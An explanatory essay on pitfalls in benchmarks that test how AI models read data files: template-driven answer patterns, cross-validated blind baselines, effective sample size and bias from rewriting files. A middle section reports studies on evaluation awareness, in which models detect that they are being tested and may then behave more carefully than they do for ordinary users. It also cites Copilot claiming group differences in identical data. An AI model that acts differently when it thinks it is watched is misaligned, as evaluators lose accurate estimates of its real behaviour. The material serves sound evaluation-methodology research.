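Testers who need many files often write a template and fill it with different values. The answers can then follow a pattern that a model could use without reading the file. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in image and video tests. In VSI-Bench, a template-based set of questions about videos of rooms, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, which uses photographs, the depth questions ask which object is closer, and books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 that mention them.

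An ordinary blind test shows what the model already knows or can guess. Brown and colleagues measure how much more a model could learn from the test's own patterns:

1. Remove the images or videos, and keep the questions, answer options and correct answers.
2. Divide the questions at random into five parts.
3. Train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on four of the parts, including their answers.
4. Have it answer the fifth part, which it has not seen, and score the answers.
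5. Start again from the original model and hold out a different part, until every question has a score.
6. Subtract the score that the same model gets with no training on the test.

This is called cross-validation. The model never trains on the question it is answering, so it can't succeed by memorising that answer. These are its scores without images or videos:

| Benchmark | Without training | Trained on the other parts | Gain (points) |
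|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(The team calculated the gains before rounding the scores.)

The gains were largest on the two benchmarks built from templates. On MMMU, which covers academic subjects, the model gained almost nothing from the other questions, but GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Correct answers without the images there come mostly from a model's prior knowledge. A tester needs both checks because a test can pass one and fail the other.

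Dividing the questions randomly can exaggerate the gain if several of them concern the same room. When the team kept all questions about a room in the same part, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of the patterns are shared across rooms. The CV-Bench figure is less certain, because repeated runs gave gains of roughly 13 to 18 points.

The team then revised VSI-Bench by removing questions with predictable answers. They measured the effect on a video model that had trained on 10,000 similar questions made with the same templates. Its score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap, which represents what the video adds, grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average, so the improvement depended on which questions they removed.

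However, the revision removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. It also changed the mix by removing 85.7% of one type of question about directions but only 2.3% of an easier type. The team wrote the filters by hand for each type of question, and an automatic method that removed as many questions widened the difference only to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. The team also didn't repeat the cross-validation on the revised test, so they don't know how much a model could still learn from it.

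A chat assistant that gets each file in a new conversation can't learn a tester's patterns from one file to the next. It can still benefit from them by luck if its most common guess is also the tester's most common answer. And if the tester publishes the template, later models may train on files made with it. Training a video model on 10,000 questions similar to those in VSI-Bench, but not taken from it, raised the model's blind score on that test by 18.8 points.

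With only 20 files, a tester can do a version of the check by hand, guessing that each file's answer is the most common one among the other 19. If the busiest hour is 8 in 14 of the files, this gets 70% right. But a score below chance doesn't mean the answers are safe from guessing. If ten files have the higher peak in the morning and ten in the evening, the method gets every file wrong, because setting one file aside always leaves the other answer in the majority.

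### Files that look like a test

A model can also notice signs that a file was invented. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) includes a rubric for judging how realistic a test scenario is, which deducts points for generic names such as "Tech Company" and for overly convenient coincidences. An invented spreadsheet might similarly have exactly 1,000 rows, no missing values and countries called "Country 1" and "Country 2". Claude noticed such a sign when it suggested that Frailey's copied groups might be a test.

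Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and asked which were which. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Li and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025), in which the best of nine models scored 0.83.

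These scores are best read as upper limits on how often a model would notice a test unprompted. Asking the question draws the model's attention to the possibility, and the team chose the wording that worked best for each model. The subject matter may also have helped, because the tests contained many short questions while the real conversations included many coding sessions. In one experiment, all the judges found the real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like, and differences between the models that wrote the conversations accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings.

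*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines the internal activations of six models instead of asking the models questions. Simple classifiers trained on these activations could separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 in each model. This shows that the activations contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the models use it when they answer.

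The evidence for tables is more mixed. Slokom, Slokom and Kante (*LLM-as-a-Discriminator*, 2026) asked a LLaMA model and a Gemini model to label samples of tables as real or synthetic. On census data, LLaMA labelled most samples synthetic, which could reflect a habit of giving that answer more than an ability to recognise synthetic data. Gemini did worse on two kinds of synthetic table when it also received information about the distributions.

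Programs trained to detect artificial tables have had clearer success. In *Generating Realistic Tabular Data with Large Language Models* (2024), a classifier detected more than 92% of the rows made by older generators but only 73% of those made by a newer one. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), which looks for invented tables in scientific papers, also found that tables made with a simple prompt were easier to detect than those made by a more elaborate process. A data file that a tester gets by simply asking a chatbot is therefore probably one of the easier kinds to detect.

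A model that recognises a test can change the result in two ways. It may check the file more carefully than it would for an ordinary user, so the tester overestimates its everyday performance. Or it may respond to a flaw in the file instead of reading the data. For example, a tester might use a program to swap the rentals at hours 8 and 17, and the program might also turn every whole number into a decimal, so that 231 becomes 231.0. A model that outputs "these values look altered" would be correct, but it could give that answer without identifying the busiest hour.

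To tell whether a model is reading the counts or only responding to signs of editing, the tester can run the unaltered files through the same program and make a harmless change to them, such as swapping the counts at hours 11 and 14. All the files then carry the same signs of editing, but only some have a higher evening peak. A model that reads the counts will give different answers for the two kinds of file, while one that responds only to the editing will treat them alike. The tester can also ask the model whether a file looks artificial, but should do so in a separate conversation so that the question doesn't affect the description.

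### Twenty files from four templates

Files made from one template resemble each other, so a model that reads one correctly is likely to read the others correctly too. Twenty such files therefore tell a tester less than 20 unrelated ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard formula from survey research to correct for this:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

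Here n is the number of files, m is the number per template, and ρ is the correlation between results on files from the same template. If four templates produce five files each and ρ is 0.5, the effective number is 20/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 6.7, so the 20 files provide roughly as much information as seven independent ones.

Adding more files from the same templates hardly helps. With 100 files from each of the four templates, the effective sample size is only 7.9, and it can never exceed eight. Using 20 templates with one file each would give an effective sample size of 20. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that if files from one template always gave the same result, each template would count as a single observation.

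The correction matters less for ruling out guessing in a matching test, because the true file is drawn at random separately each time. A judge who is guessing has only a 3% chance of getting eight or more of 20 right, however similar the files are. *GYROval* (2026) cites the general principle that the need for a correction depends on how the items were sampled and assigned, not just on whether they are correlated.

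The four templates limit any conclusion about other files. If the judge gets nine of 20 right, the usual standard error of that 45% is about 11 percentage points, but the corrected one is about 19.

The effect on tests with null files is also large. The 14% upper limit for 20 null files without a false claim assumed that the files were independent. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the false-claim rate vary from one template to another and gives an upper limit of about 29% with a correlation of 0.5. Replacing 20 with 6.7 in the original formula gives 36%, but she warns that this is only a rough approximation.

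In practice the tester doesn't know the correlation and can't estimate it well from four templates. *evalci* (2026), a program for analysing test results, handles related items by repeatedly resampling whole groups. But there are only 35 different ways to draw four groups from four with repeats allowed, so the error bars are crude. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for another widely used correction. In simulations with grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size tested. A tester with four templates should at least report each template's result and use any extra time to add new templates.

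### Changing the files until the result looks right

Testers normally try out their files and fix the ones that don't work. This biases the result if they use the model's answers to decide which files to fix.

Suppose a model describes half of all files correctly, and the tester rewrites each failed file once, thinking it must have been confusing. If the rewriting makes no real difference, the model will pass half of the rewritten files, and its score will rise from 50% to 75%. If the tester instead wants a difficult test and rewrites each file the model passes, the score will fall to 25%. With up to three rewrites per file, the scores become 94% and 6%. The model is equally good in every case, though each change may have seemed reasonable.

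The bias also distorts comparisons between models. If a tester makes files harder by watching one model fail, the files are likely to be easier for a different model, which will then look better than it is.

A tester can avoid this by using some files only for practice. Once the instructions and scoring work, the tester makes a new set of files, stops changing the procedure, and reports every result. The tester should remove a faulty file only for a reason that someone could have given without seeing any model's answer, such as a wrong answer key.

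### What the remedies cost

The tester takes a real file, such as a company's bicycle rental records, and makes a second version with the counts at hours 8 and 17 swapped. The model describes each version in a separate conversation, and the pair counts as correct only if both descriptions name the right peak. A model that ignores the counts and always names the same peak gets no pairs right, while one that guesses at random between the two hours gets 25% right on average. The files keep the odd formatting and missing values of real data. However, each pair tests only one fact and counts as one observation, so 20 observations require 40 descriptions. The swap can also contradict another part of the file, such as a column showing how many bicycles were out each hour. And many companies won't let a tester upload real records.

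Several people could write the files independently. If ten people write two files each and the correlation between one person's files is 0.5, the effective number of files is 13.3, compared with 6.7 for the four templates. The files will vary more in quality, so someone has to check them. Zhou and colleagues found that models from different companies share assumptions, so several language models are a weaker substitute for several people. When Yuan and colleagues combined several models, the correlation between scores on their generated tests and on a test made by people rose from 0.655 to 0.833. But the models also rephrased each other's questions and corrected each other's answers, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from using different models.

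Kaur recommends that independent organisations keep test material under controlled access. DABStep, a data analysis benchmark, does part of this. According to *DS-STAR* (2025), its correct answers are secret, and testers submit results to an official server for scoring. However, all 450 questions use the same seven data files, so they are far from independent of one another. Secrecy also makes it harder for others to find mistakes in the answers, and Nie and colleagues found such mistakes in several widely used benchmarks. If the model runs on a company's servers, that company receives the files with the first test.

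Before running the test, the tester writes down what a model that reads each file would report and what a model that guesses would report. For the swapped bicycle table, a model that reads might report that the evening peak is higher, and a model that guesses might report that the morning peak is higher. If the two predictions are the same, the file can't be used to tell reading from guessing, and the tester learns this before paying for any runs. The main drawback is less flexibility, because an interesting result that nobody predicted has to be confirmed on a new set of files.

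A person or simple program that sees only the headings can show that a test is too easy to guess, but if they fail, a model may still succeed. In the Shared Imagination study, the models guessed far better than the researchers did. Language models that aren't given the file are a stricter baseline. Nie and colleagues ran five of them and removed any question that at least three answered correctly. If all five guessed at random among four options, this rule would remove about 10% of the questions, while a rule that removed every question with at least one correct answer would remove about 76%.

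Removing guessable questions leaves mostly questions with surprising answers. Most real files contain patterns people would expect, so a score on the remaining questions no longer estimates how well the model describes ordinary files.

The tester should also have a simple program answer the questions from the full file. A program that looks up the highest count should always find the busiest hour. If its result differs from the answer key, the key or the question is probably wrong.

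### When only an invented file has a known answer

Despite these problems, some tests need invented data. If a model says that real British and American survey responses differ in tone, the claim is hard to disprove, because the two groups probably do differ a little. Kucharski could show that Copilot's claims were false only because he had copied the same responses under both labels. Other tests use invented data for similar reasons. The tables in bluffbench have names that suggest a relationship that isn't there, and Silvestri and colleagues used a synthetic table because no model could have memorised it.

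Shared expectations between the tester and the model matter less in these tests. Country labels encourage the model to report a difference even when the data contain none, so a model that relies on its expectations will fail. Such a test also requires files with a real difference, and the tester can choose the size of that difference to find out how small it can be before the model misses it.

A failure on such a file is more informative than a pass. If the groups are identical, the model's statement that one of them is three times as likely to want a career in the arts is false, however artificial the file looks. The failure shows that the model can make this mistake, though not how often it would do so with a user's file. Kaur makes a similar point about safety tests, where one reproducible failure proves that a model can produce a harmful answer, but no number of clean results can prove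 that it never will.

She also recommends a positive control, running the test on a model known to have the fault to see how often the test detects it. With data files, the tester can do this easily by giving a model the headings without the rows, asking it to describe the file anyway, and scoring the result like any other description. If these blind descriptions pass as often as descriptions of the full files, the test doesn't distinguish reading from guessing, and the tester has to change the files before using the test.
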